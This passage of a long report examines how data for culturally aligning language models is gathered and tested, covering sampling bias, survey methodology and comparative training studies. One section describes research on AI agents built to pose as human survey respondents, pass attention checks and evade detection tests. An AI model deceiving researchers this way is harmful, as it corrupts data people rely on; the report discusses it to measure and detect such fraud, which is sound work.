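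A larger sample reduces the calculated uncertainty but not the bias, so an error of the same size is much harder to attribute to chance. The California estimate therefore wasn't necessarily further from the truth than the Vermont one. The errors for Kamala Harris followed the same pattern, but in fewer states and less severely.

Matching fails when the volunteers differ from everyone else in ways that the matched characteristics don't capture. Suppose that 70 percent of a country is religious, but only 40 percent of the annotators are, even though they match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Among religious people, 65 percent prefer a spiritual condolence to a secular one, and among the rest, 20 percent do. True support for the spiritual condolence is 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 20, or 51.5 percent. The matched sample gives 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 20, or 38 percent, so a developer would wrongly conclude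 that the country prefers the secular one.

### Who is missing from the community datasets

CultureBank has the least information about whom it counts. People who watch videos about culture shock without commenting are left out, while someone who comments often can be counted many times. Researchers don't know the age, education or home country of most commenters, so they can't weight the data. A perfect agreement score means that the commenters agreed, but it is weak evidence of what share of a country agrees.

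PRISM has better records, which also show where it falls short. Outside the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to give each region a similar share. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated. Even the two census-matched samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

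Kirk and colleagues also found that 84 percent of their participants in late 2023 had used a language model, either directly or through another product. This is probably well above the figure for the general public at the time, and matching the sample to the population on age, ethnicity and gender would not correct the difference. People who already use chatbots and people who have never tried one may prefer different replies.

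Language is the biggest barrier to taking part in Community Alignment. Its annotators needed some English even to judge replies in Hindi, and only about a tenth of Indians told the 2011 census that they spoke English. If Indians who don't speak English differ from those who do in education, religion or where they live, adding more annotators from the same pool won't represent them.

Smaller recruited samples have the same weakness. BLEnD's five annotators per question had to be people the researchers or their recruiters could reach. Most participants in the Global Study of Everyday Norms were students, although that study did check its averages on values against nationally representative surveys.

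People can also lie about where they live. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, describes how a researcher named Litman found a trade in worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many suspected bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. In a dataset about national culture, their answers can be recorded under the wrong country.

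### When the respondent may be an AI

Since 2025, researchers have also had to consider whether an online respondent is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete surveys on its own. The agent received a fictional person's age, income, education and other traits, remembered its earlier answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. It usually declined tasks that few humans could do, such as reciting the Constitution.

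Each survey cost the agent's operator about 5 cents, while a typical survey might pay $1.50. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents each.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the experiment shows less than its title suggests. Completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and behavior over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. A different group of researchers had taken response-time patterns in one of their Prolific datasets as signs of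 bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they conceded that these patterns were not sufficient evidence.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated how common AI agents are in practice. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and ordinary agents often failed, such as tests of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Then they ran a survey with these tests on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

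| Respondents | Share failing at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The small difference between Prolific's figure and the in-person one may be due to chance. A person who looks up an answer and pastes it in could also fail a test, so a failure doesn't prove that the respondent is an AI agent. An agent that an expert built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned, so fraudsters have little reason to copy it yet.

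A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The study used participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain the lower figures. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check the detector. The two studies report different levels, but Mechanical Turk is by far the worst in both, so the choice of platform matters a great deal.

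AI help with written answers seems to be more common than fully automated participation. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3 percent of respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

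AI-generated answers make a cultural target circular. A developer collects human answers to find out where a model differs from people. If some come from a model, the target moves toward the model's own answers, and the model's score improves without any change in its behavior. Suppose 40 percent of people prefer a secular condolence, but one in ten responses comes from an agent that always picks the secular reply. The measured share rises to 46 percent. Written answers may also become blander. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research suggesting that AI-written answers could make people seem more accepting of other groups than they are.

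The older datasets are less exposed to this risk. CultureBank's TikTok comments date from 2019 to 2023, mostly before chatbots were in wide use. PRISM discouraged participants from using AI to write their answers, and Community Alignment used attention tests and had people audit the written explanations. The risk is greater for anyone who extends these datasets now, particularly by asking online workers to describe their customs or values in their own words.

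Fraud is harder when researchers choose the respondents. Pew Research Center estimates that someone running AI accounts could make $30,000 a month on opt-in surveys, but $22 on a panel like its own, where nobody can sign up uninvited and members take fewer than two surveys a month. Westwood also thinks that samples drawn from addresses are probably immune. Face-to-face interviews protect even better against AI, although interviewers sometimes make up answers.

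### Problems in the World Values Survey

National value surveys can't control who agrees to an interview. If some of the selected people don't take part, the bias in the average is:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of respondents − average of nonrespondents)

If 60 percent of the people selected for a survey agree to an interview, and their support for a statement is 10 percentage points higher than that of the people who refuse, the survey overstates support by 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. That is more than the 3-point margin of sampling error for 1,200 people. Response rates in the World Values Survey vary widely between countries, so nonresponse can also create or hide differences between countries.

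Probability surveys also miss some people. Interviewing only people in private households excludes those in prisons, care homes and barracks. People whose language falls below the 15 percent threshold for translation are formally part of the survey population but may not be able to answer.

A correct translation can still change what a question measures, as with the question of whether most people can be trusted. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel showed in 2011, using the survey's data, that "most people" suggests a narrower circle of acquaintances in countries such as China than in Western ones. Part of the measured difference in trust between countries therefore comes from whom respondents had in mind, and this carries over to the Inglehart–Welzel map.

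Fieldwork also varies. In the seventh wave, some teams finished before the pandemic and others worked during it. Most teams interview people in their homes, but some have used the post or the web. People tend to be more open about sensitive subjects such as homosexuality when no interviewer is present, so some differences between countries may come from the method. Respondents in authoritarian countries may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that they distrust the government, a problem that better sampling wouldn't fix.

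These problems make the survey less precise than its margins of error suggest. Its documentation still lets critics look for most of them, which they usually can't do with a set of hashtag comments. The comparison with Household Pulse also suggests checking a probability sample's response rate before treating it as better than an opt-in sample.

### When representativeness matters

A developer who only needs a list of existing views can do well with volunteers, because one sincere person is enough to show that someone holds a view. If 5 percent of a population holds it, a random sample of 60 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

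1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the view is only half as common among volunteers, the chance falls to 78 percent, and recruiting about 120 volunteers instead of 60 would bring it back to 95 percent. More recruitment can therefore offset a moderate bias, but it won't reveal the view if the people who hold it never use the platform. A developer looking for missing views should therefore recruit from several places, including offline.

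The same goes for a collection of customs. Bias matters much more when someone uses the collection to claim how many people do or think something. If a model matches a population's spread of answers, every probability it assigns is such a claim. So is a chatbot's statement that a view is fringe or that most people in a country disapprove of something.

Preference data fall between these cases. They can show that some people want a spiritual reply and others a secular one. But if a developer trains a single model on the majority choice, a small error in the estimated share of people who want each reply can change which one everyone gets, as it did in the religious country.

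### Combining a small random sample with a large opt-in one

Probability samples are expensive, and most proposals in this field need far more judgments than a national survey could collect. Statisticians therefore look for ways to use a small probability sample to correct a large opt-in one.

A developer could reduce this bias by asking every annotator a question from a national value survey, such as how important religion is to them, then weighting the annotators to match the survey's answers. In the religious country, each religious annotator would count 70/40, or 1.75 times, and each of the others 30/60, or 0.5 times. Support for the spiritual reply would rise from 38 percent to the correct 51.5 percent. This works in the example because religious annotators like the same replies as religious people in general. If the religious people who join online platforms are less devout or more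 used to chatbots than those who don't, some bias will remain.

Another method averages the two estimates and gives more weight to the one with less error. If the probability sample has a typical random error of *s*, and the opt-in sample has a random error of *t* and a bias of *b*, the best weight for the opt-in estimate is:

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*² + *b*²)

The table applies this to a probability sample of 1,200 people and an opt-in sample of 50,000. The subgroup makes up 5 percent of each. The biases are similar to the average errors that Pew found for all adults and for young adults. All figures are in percentage points.

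| | Typical error, probability sample alone | Opt-in bias | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1.4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Subgroup with smaller bias | 6.5 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Subgroup with larger bias | 6.5 | 11 | 5.6 |

The 50,000 volunteers add almost nothing to the estimate for the whole country. They help with the subgroup, where the probability sample has only 60 people, though they help less when the bias is large. In practice, nobody knows the bias in advance, and 60 people give only a rough estimate of it. If the developer underestimates the bias, the combined estimate can be worse than the probability sample alone. Similarly, according to Pew Research Center's lecture slides, a hybrid design may raise or lower the error depending on the subgroup.

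## What training on each kind of data does to a model

A developer with a good estimate of what people in a country think still has to get a model to act on it. Supporters of richer data expect stories, customs and rated replies to work better in training than survey answers, because they are closer to the behavior a developer wants.

Researchers disagree about how well survey answers predict concrete choices. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that people's general value profiles only weakly predict what they prioritize in a particular situation, and that their priorities can reverse from one topic to the next. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turned World Values Survey questions into dilemmas, such as a workplace decision about religion, and found that people's survey answers significantly predicted their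 choices for most of the values it covered. These results can both be right, because a statistically significant link can still be weak, and a dilemma written from a survey question resembles that question more than everyday situations do.

### Survey answers, Wikipedia and stories about manners

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of training on different kinds of data. It covered ten languages, each paired with one or two countries: Arabic (Iraq and Jordan), Bengali (Bangladesh), Chinese (China), English (United States), German (Germany), Greek (Greece), Korean (South Korea), Portuguese (Brazil), Spanish (Argentina and Mexico) and Turkish (Turkey).

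The researchers trained a separate adapter for each culture, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. The training data came from World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles about the culture, or NormAd, a set of etiquette stories that GPT-4 wrote from an Australian guide. They tried each source alone and in combination.

In the main test, the models judged whether 68,607 texts from 59 datasets were offensive by the standards of the culture concerned. A second test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics, where cultural training should make no difference. Both scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and drop with both missed cases and false alarms.

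### The distinctiveness score

If each adapter has learned its own culture, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts and the Arabic adapter on Arabic ones. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with a score they call C-DIST:

*D* = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*Mᵢᵢ* / maxⱼ *Mⱼᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of cultures and *Mⱼᵢ* is the F1 score of culture *j*'s adapter on culture *i*'s texts. For each culture, the formula divides the score of its own adapter on its texts by the best score any adapter got on them, then averages the results across cultures. An invented example with two cultures shows how it works.

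| | Arabic texts | Korean texts |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic adapter | 30 | 45 |
| Korean adapter | 40 | 50 |

On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter scores 30 and the Korean adapter scores 40, so the Arabic adapter gets 0.75 of the best score. On Korean texts, the Korean adapter has the best score, so it gets 1. The average is 0.875, which looks high even though the Korean adapter scored highest on both sets of texts.

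A worse problem is that a high *D* can mean either that the adapters are specialists or that they are interchangeable. *D* falls when an adapter loses on its own culture's texts but does not rise when the adapter wins by a wide margin, so two identical adapters, which would tie on every test, would score a perfect 1.0.

### What the richer data added

The table shows the distinctiveness score (D) and the offensiveness score (F1) for instruction-tuned versions of three models.

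| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: D | F1 | Gemma 2 9B: D | F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: D | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.0 | – | 40.4 | – | 49.1 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 0.81 | 39.2 | 0.92 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 35.4 | 0.83 | 36.7 | 0.89 | 44.2 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 38.4 | 0.79 | 37.1 | 0.91 | 48.3 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 0.80 | 37.3 | 0.90 | 46.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 0.83 | 40.0 | 0.94 | 47.7 |
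| All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 0.73 | 37.9 | 0.86 | 44.1 |

Adding NormAd to the survey answers raised distinctiveness in all three models. Adding Wikipedia raised it only in Llama, and adding both sources left Llama's score unchanged and lowered the scores of the other two. Adilazuarda and colleagues' claim in their abstract that the narratives "consistently improve cultural distinctiveness" is therefore too broad. NormAd alone beat the survey alone only in Llama, so the results better support adding norms to survey answers than replacing the answers with norms.

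The offensiveness scores are less encouraging. Training on the survey and NormAd together raised Llama's score by 11 points, but none of the six data mixes improved Gemma's or Qwen's score over having no cultural training.

Llama's results for each adapter are another reason to doubt the rise in distinctiveness. With survey data, a culture's own adapter was best on only two of the ten sets of texts. The Spanish adapter was best on eight, including the Arabic, Bengali and Turkish ones. With NormAd added, a culture's own adapter was best on just one set, yet *D* rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

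This happened mainly because the adapters became more alike. The average score for adapters from other cultures, as a share of the best score on each set, also rose, from about 0.72 to 0.81, so the advantage of using a culture's own adapter grew only from about 0.04 to 0.08.

Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained a single adapter on survey answers from all ten cultures. With Llama, it scored 34.6 on offensiveness, several points above the separate adapters. It had more training data, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that survey training gave each separate adapter useful knowledge of one culture.

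### Learning to answer in the right format

A model can also improve on a cultural test by learning to follow instructions. For example, a model that would classify 60 percent of Korean texts correctly if it always chose an option would get about 48 percent right if it rambled instead one time in five. Practice with multiple-choice questions on any subject could stop the rambling and raise its score to 60 percent without teaching it anything about Korea.

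In the study, 21 percent of Llama's replies on the offensiveness test were invalid before training, and survey training halved that share. Gemma's and Qwen's invalid replies disappeared, but their scores still fell by about a point, so their judgments of the texts probably got slightly worse.

Better-formatted replies can't explain Llama's large gain from NormAd, because adding NormAd to the survey data reduced invalid replies only from 10.8 to 8.9 percent. The gain is the study's best evidence for richer data. But Llama may have learned the type of question as well as the cultures, because judging whether someone's behavior in a NormAd story is acceptable is much closer to judging whether a text is offensive than answering a survey question about God is.

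The general knowledge test shows the same effect in reverse. After training on NormAd alone, Llama's score fell from 45.4 to 19.6, but 72 percent of its replies were invalid, so the drop is weak evidence that it lost knowledge. Adding survey answers back to the training data eliminated the invalid replies and raised the score to 50.4. The survey data kept the model giving valid answers to multiple-choice questions.

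### Closer to people's answers, but less varied

Training a model on survey answers can bring its answers closer to people's, but can also make it treat different people as if they were the same. *Aligned but Flattened*, a September 2026 paper by researchers in Tianjin and Singapore, tested six open-weight models on 31 World Values Survey questions. The models answered as 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries, using details such as age, region, education and social class. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the answers of 20 people per country, about 24,000 examples, and tested them on respondents who were not in the training data.

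The alignment score measured how close each answer was to the real respondent's, with partial credit on ordered scales. The diversity score measured how much answers differed between personas from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points but sharply reduced diversity in every model.

| | Diversity before | Diversity after | Chose most common human answer, before | Chose most common human answer, after |
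|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 41% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 42% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 39% | 52% |
| People | 37.9 | – | 50% | – |

Some of this collapse comes from the test, which set the temperature to zero so that a model always gave its most likely answer. If 60 percent of Nigerians and 55 percent of Uruguayans chose the same option, a model that had learned both percentages exactly would still give that option for everyone in both countries. The fine-tuned models may have learned more about the spread of answers than this test could detect.

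The test can't explain all of it, though. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents said "somewhat", the most common answer, but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time.

The researchers also followed the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched worst. With the full training set, three models got better at matching this group and three got worse, with Qwen2.5 dropping from 51.5 to 37.6. When the researchers left Americans and Australians out of the training data, all six models got worse. Removing two Western countries evidently doesn't by itself make a model better at matching a neglected group elsewhere.

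Every model in this study learned from survey answers, so the results don't show that community data would preserve more variety. Preference training can narrow a model's answers too.

### Improving one group at another's expense

A developer could also focus on the people whom a model represents worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and Qwen3 4B, a Chinese one. They described 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. For each group, each model rated 100 times, on a scale from 1 to 10, how important God was in the members' lives. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and those of real respondents.

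The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American, and the five that Qwen matched worst were all Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained an adapter for each model on those groups' most common answers to other survey questions. They left out everything about religion so the models couldn't memorize the right answer.

Bielik moved closer to all five of its target groups, and its distance from them fell by an average of 16.8 percent. Qwen's distance from its targets rose by 13.9 percent. Qwen is a smaller model and started further from the right answers, but the study can't show which difference mattered.

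Bielik's improvement was uneven. Its average distance from the Slovak groups fell by 10.4 percent, but its distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50.2 percent. The five groups it matched worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterward. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the adapter pushed answers upward for everyone, which helped with Americans and Slovaks, whose averages were 6.7 and 6.4, but hurt with the Chinese, whose average was 2.8.

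Bielik may mostly have learned to choose higher numbers, though the researchers see its gain as evidence that cultural knowledge carried over from politics and economics to religion. If the model had learned something specific to Americans, its answers for Chinese people should have changed much less than they did.

The average across all the groups outside the training set did not change significantly, because the gains and losses partly canceled out. A developer therefore needs to check each country separately. Using the adapter only for American users would avoid the harm to Chinese users, but that requires knowing which users are American. The evidence comes from only one survey question and two models.

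### Few direct comparisons

Very few studies directly compare training on survey data with training on community data, and almost none ask local people to judge open-ended replies. The main exception is PLURAL, whose survey-based model did at least as well with Indian and Brazilian judges as a model trained on Community Alignment.

*PALMs* suggests the opposite. It compares small Llama models trained on Community Alignment's preferences with CultureLLM, a model trained on survey data. The four tests covered personality, CultureBank's customs, Pew opinion questions and moral questions from the World Values Survey. Ordinary preference training averaged 0.63 out of 1 across five countries, compared with 0.45 for CultureLLM and 0.49 for a small Llama with no cultural training.

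The comparison is badly uneven. The preference-trained models had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers retrained all of them on 92,000 to 193,000 pairs per country. CultureLLM was an adapter on a model with 70 billion parameters, and its training took about an hour. It did worse than the untrained small model even on the World Values Survey questions, in all five countries. Survey training could be to blame, but so could a poorly tuned baseline. (Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any extra training, also averaged 0.63.)

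*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tests the value of local judgments in a better-controlled experiment. The researchers had native speakers rate replies to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, then trained four models to prefer the highest-rated reply to the lowest-rated one. GPT-4o scored the trained models' open-ended replies from 1 to 10, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

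Models trained on the local ratings scored higher than those trained on any general-purpose preference dataset in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language. Llama 3.1 8B's score on Chinese culture rose from 3.8 to 4.9 with the local ratings, but only to 4.2 with the best general-purpose dataset. Mistral 7B, which had little information about these cultures to begin with, barely improved.

Guo and colleagues also found that the training method can matter more than the data. Training Gemma 2 9B to imitate replies from CARE lowered its score on Japanese culture from 5.1 to 3.5, while training it on CARE's preference pairs raised the score from 5.1 to 5.3. If one study trains a model to imitate survey answers and another trains on preference pairs, their results may differ because of the method alone. The CARE study didn't test a survey-trained model, so it can't show whether local ratings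 are better than survey answers.

Newer work doesn't always involve local people either. *NORMCRAFT* used Claude-based annotators to choose the questions for its CultureBank test, and nobody checked their choices.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test could start with five copies of one model and use South Korea as the first country. Each copy would be trained with the same method on the same number of Korean-language examples, say 5,000. Every example would contain a user's message, a better reply and a worse one.

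The first four copies would each learn from a different kind of data: survey answers, ratings of social norms, customs described by Koreans, and Koreans' choices between replies. The fifth copy would learn from survey answers with the countries shuffled. This data would contain no reliable information about Korea, so any improvement in the fifth copy would come from practice with the format.

Koreans who did not contribute to the training data would then compare the copies' replies to open-ended questions, without knowing which copy wrote each one. They should say which reply they would rather receive and, separately, which better fits what people in Korea expect. About 400 independent comparisons between two copies would give a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points. The 50 comparisons in CultureBank's human test gave a margin of about 14 points.

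Researchers should ask each copy the same question several times at an ordinary temperature to see whether training has made its replies less varied. They should also repeat the experiment in a second country and test both models on both countries' questions. If the Korean model does better than a Brazilian one on Korean questions but worse on Brazilian questions, it has learned something specific to Korea. This comparison would avoid the flaw in the distinctiveness score, because identical models would tie.

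To put every source in the same format, a language model would have to turn the survey answers into conversations, as PLURAL's did, and it could introduce its own assumptions about Korea. Researchers could have Koreans check a sample of those conversations, then run a second round with each source in its original form to see whether the ranking changes.

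## Whether the country is the right group to represent

A test that asks South Koreans to judge a model treats them as one group, and most alternatives to national averages also treat a country as one group. BLEnD mostly collected answers country by country, NormAd-ETI gives each story one correct label per country, and many tests of distributional pluralism use a country's spread of answers. This makes sense if people's values depend heavily on which country they live in, and statisticians have a standard way to measure how much they do.

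### Variation between and within countries

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variance of country averages around the overall average by the total variance, which also includes how much people differ from their own country's average:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Suppose two equally large countries average 4 and 6 on a ten-point question, with a standard deviation of 2 within each. Each country's average lies 1 point from the overall average of 5, so the between-country variance is 1. The within-country variance is 4, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If answers within each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will give a higher answer than a random person from the other country about 24 percent of the time.

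*Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculates ICCs for 243 items in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Judges sorted many of the items by subject, and the table shows the average ICC for each of six subjects.

| Subject | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
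| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Even on sexuality, more than two-thirds of the variation lies within countries. But a low ICC doesn't always mean that compatriots disagree. The importance of family has a very low ICC because people almost everywhere value family highly.

Three of the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map concern God, homosexuality and abortion, and countries differ unusually strongly on these subjects. A model's position on the map may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model matches a country's views on the economy or science.

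Errors also push these percentages in opposite directions. Careless answers add to the variation within countries and lower the ICC. If people in different countries understand a question differently, as they do with trust in "most people", the ICC can rise even when their values don't differ.

### What averages can and cannot tell a developer

Psychologists disagree about what such figures mean. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most and rejected strong claims about culture's influence.

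In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) reply that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals are the wrong test. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls people toward its central tendency while other forces pull them elsewhere. In their view, averaging removes individual noise and reveals that tendency.

The arithmetic supports them on one point. If researchers interview *n* people per country, the reliability of the country averages is:

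*n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of only 5 percent and 1,200 people per country, the reliability of the country averages is 0.98 out of 1. A second survey with new respondents would find almost the same differences between countries, even though one could infer little about a person from their country.

Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, treat comparing societies and comparing individuals as separate research aims. A developer needs country averages to tell whether a model's answers are closer to Finland's or Jordan's, but needs to know how much Jordanians differ from one another if the chatbot advises them individually.

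The balance of differences between and within countries can change over time. Greenfield (2013) argued that the spread of cities, the internet and formal schooling should make countries more alike and increase the differences within them. But Palikot and colleagues cite later research that found tolerance and self-expression diverged between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region grew more alike.

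### Which Europeans models agree with

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined whether people's nationality or their social characteristics better predict how closely models agree with them. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions about trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times in English and kept the model's most frequent answer. For each person and question, they calculated:

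score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 2 on a five-point question and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A person's alignment score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered. The table shows how far apart some groups were, averaged across the models.

| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
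| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable with their household income | People least comfortable with it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

More educated people also scored higher. On average, the models agreed least with the youngest and oldest people, but this pattern varied by model.

Country alone explained between 7 percent (Mistral Large) and 28 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in people's scores. Fifteen social characteristics together, including education, age, religion, income and occupation, explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 percent, so each adds information the other lacks, but most of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

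These are shares of the variation in alignment scores, not in values. If a model picks the middle of a five-point scale, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 get the same score despite disagreeing completely. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score, often chose the midpoint.

Swedes might score higher than Bulgarians only because the two populations differ in education or income. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of characteristics. The differences between countries barely shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. But the reweighting worked least well for religion, the characteristic with the widest gap, so religion may still explain some of the apparent country effect.

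The result also depends on what counts as a value. On 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of being rich or helping others, country explained much less for most models, and usually less than the social characteristics did. Opinions on subjects such as gay rights may depend more on a country's politics and media than personal values do. Country might explain more in a worldwide study, since Europe has a limited range of societies.

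### When a person would rather not follow the norm

A person may not want to follow a norm that most of their country accepts. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenarios in which a model must either follow a norm or allow a personal preference that conflicts with it. They took the norms from NormAd-ETI and a collection based on Wikipedia, then had GPT-4o invent a plausible preference that went against each one. At a dinner in India, for example, the norm is to wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot.

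The host's country sets the norm. The researchers varied whether the guest came from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one, and whether each person was younger or older, male or female. They also varied whether the guest, the host or both wanted to ignore the norm.

Across six mostly small models, country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percent, age by 1 percent and gender by 0.7 percent. The models applied norms more strictly in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones, and more strictly to locals than to foreigners. Mistral 7B usually followed the norm even when both people wanted to ignore it.

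The comparison probably exaggerates the role of country, because the situations also differed between countries. Changing the country from the United States to Afghanistan could replace a question about tipping with one about wearing a hijab, while changing a guest's age left the norm the same.

Borah and colleagues also recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific. Participants said what they would do in each situation and, separately, what would be socially appropriate. Again, the country in the scenario predicted their choices best, while age and gender had no significant effect. Brazilians and Indians chose the personal preference more often than they judged it appropriate, while Americans and South Africans judged it appropriate more often than they chose it.

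Participants agreed with one another least about their own country. This may be because people know how varied their own culture is and have simpler ideas about others. If so, a dataset made by outsiders will make a norm look more widely accepted than one made by locals would. NormAd-ETI may have this problem because its norms come from a guide for Australians.

The models were poor at recognizing which situations divided people. The highest correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the variation in people's was 0.24. Telling the models to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender brought some closer to people's answers and moved others further away.

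### How a correct total can hide errors

Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of a model that perfectly matches a population of two equally large groups but gets both groups wrong.

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% |

The total variation distance is 0 for the whole population, so the model would get a perfect score on a test that used the national total, but the distance is 0.6 for each group. If A is a spiritual condolence and group 1 is religious, the model would usually offer secular condolences to religious people and spiritual ones to secular people.

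Researchers can catch this by reporting the error for each group, including the worst one. An average across groups is less reliable because it depends on how researchers draw the boundaries between them. If every group counts equally, splitting one in two doubles its influence, even if nobody's views have changed. For example, when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its people began to count as two countries instead of one in any average that weights countries equally.

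### The cost of smaller groups

Checking every group requires enough people in each. Suppose a survey has 1,500 respondents, and a researcher divides them by two sexes, three age ranges and four levels of education. That makes 24 groups. If they are equally large, each has about 62 people, and the margin of error for a percentage near 50 is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 62.5) ≈ 0.12

The margin of error for a single group is about 12 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for the whole sample. For the difference between two groups, the margin is about 18 points. A 3-point margin in every group would require more than 25,000 interviews.

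Small samples can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. Even with perfect random sampling, there is about a 71 percent chance that at least one of the 24 estimates will miss the true figure by more than its margin of error. A model trained on these estimates could learn to treat a group as unusual because of a few odd interviews. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend including questions that different groups answer similarly, to check that a model's answers don't show disagreement where there is none.

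Partial pooling moves a small group's estimate toward the overall figure. Suppose 70 percent of a group approve of something and 55 percent of the country do. If the typical sampling error is 6 points and groups typically differ from the country by 6 points, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 62.5 percent. Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it understates the difference for a group that really is unusual.

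Studying each characteristic separately would be cheaper. Four education groups of 375 people would each have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The European results offer some support for this approach, because Wightman and colleagues found that allowing for combinations of characteristics barely improved their predictions. But they were predicting agreement with models, so the same may not be true of people's opinions.

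### Which groups researchers have tested

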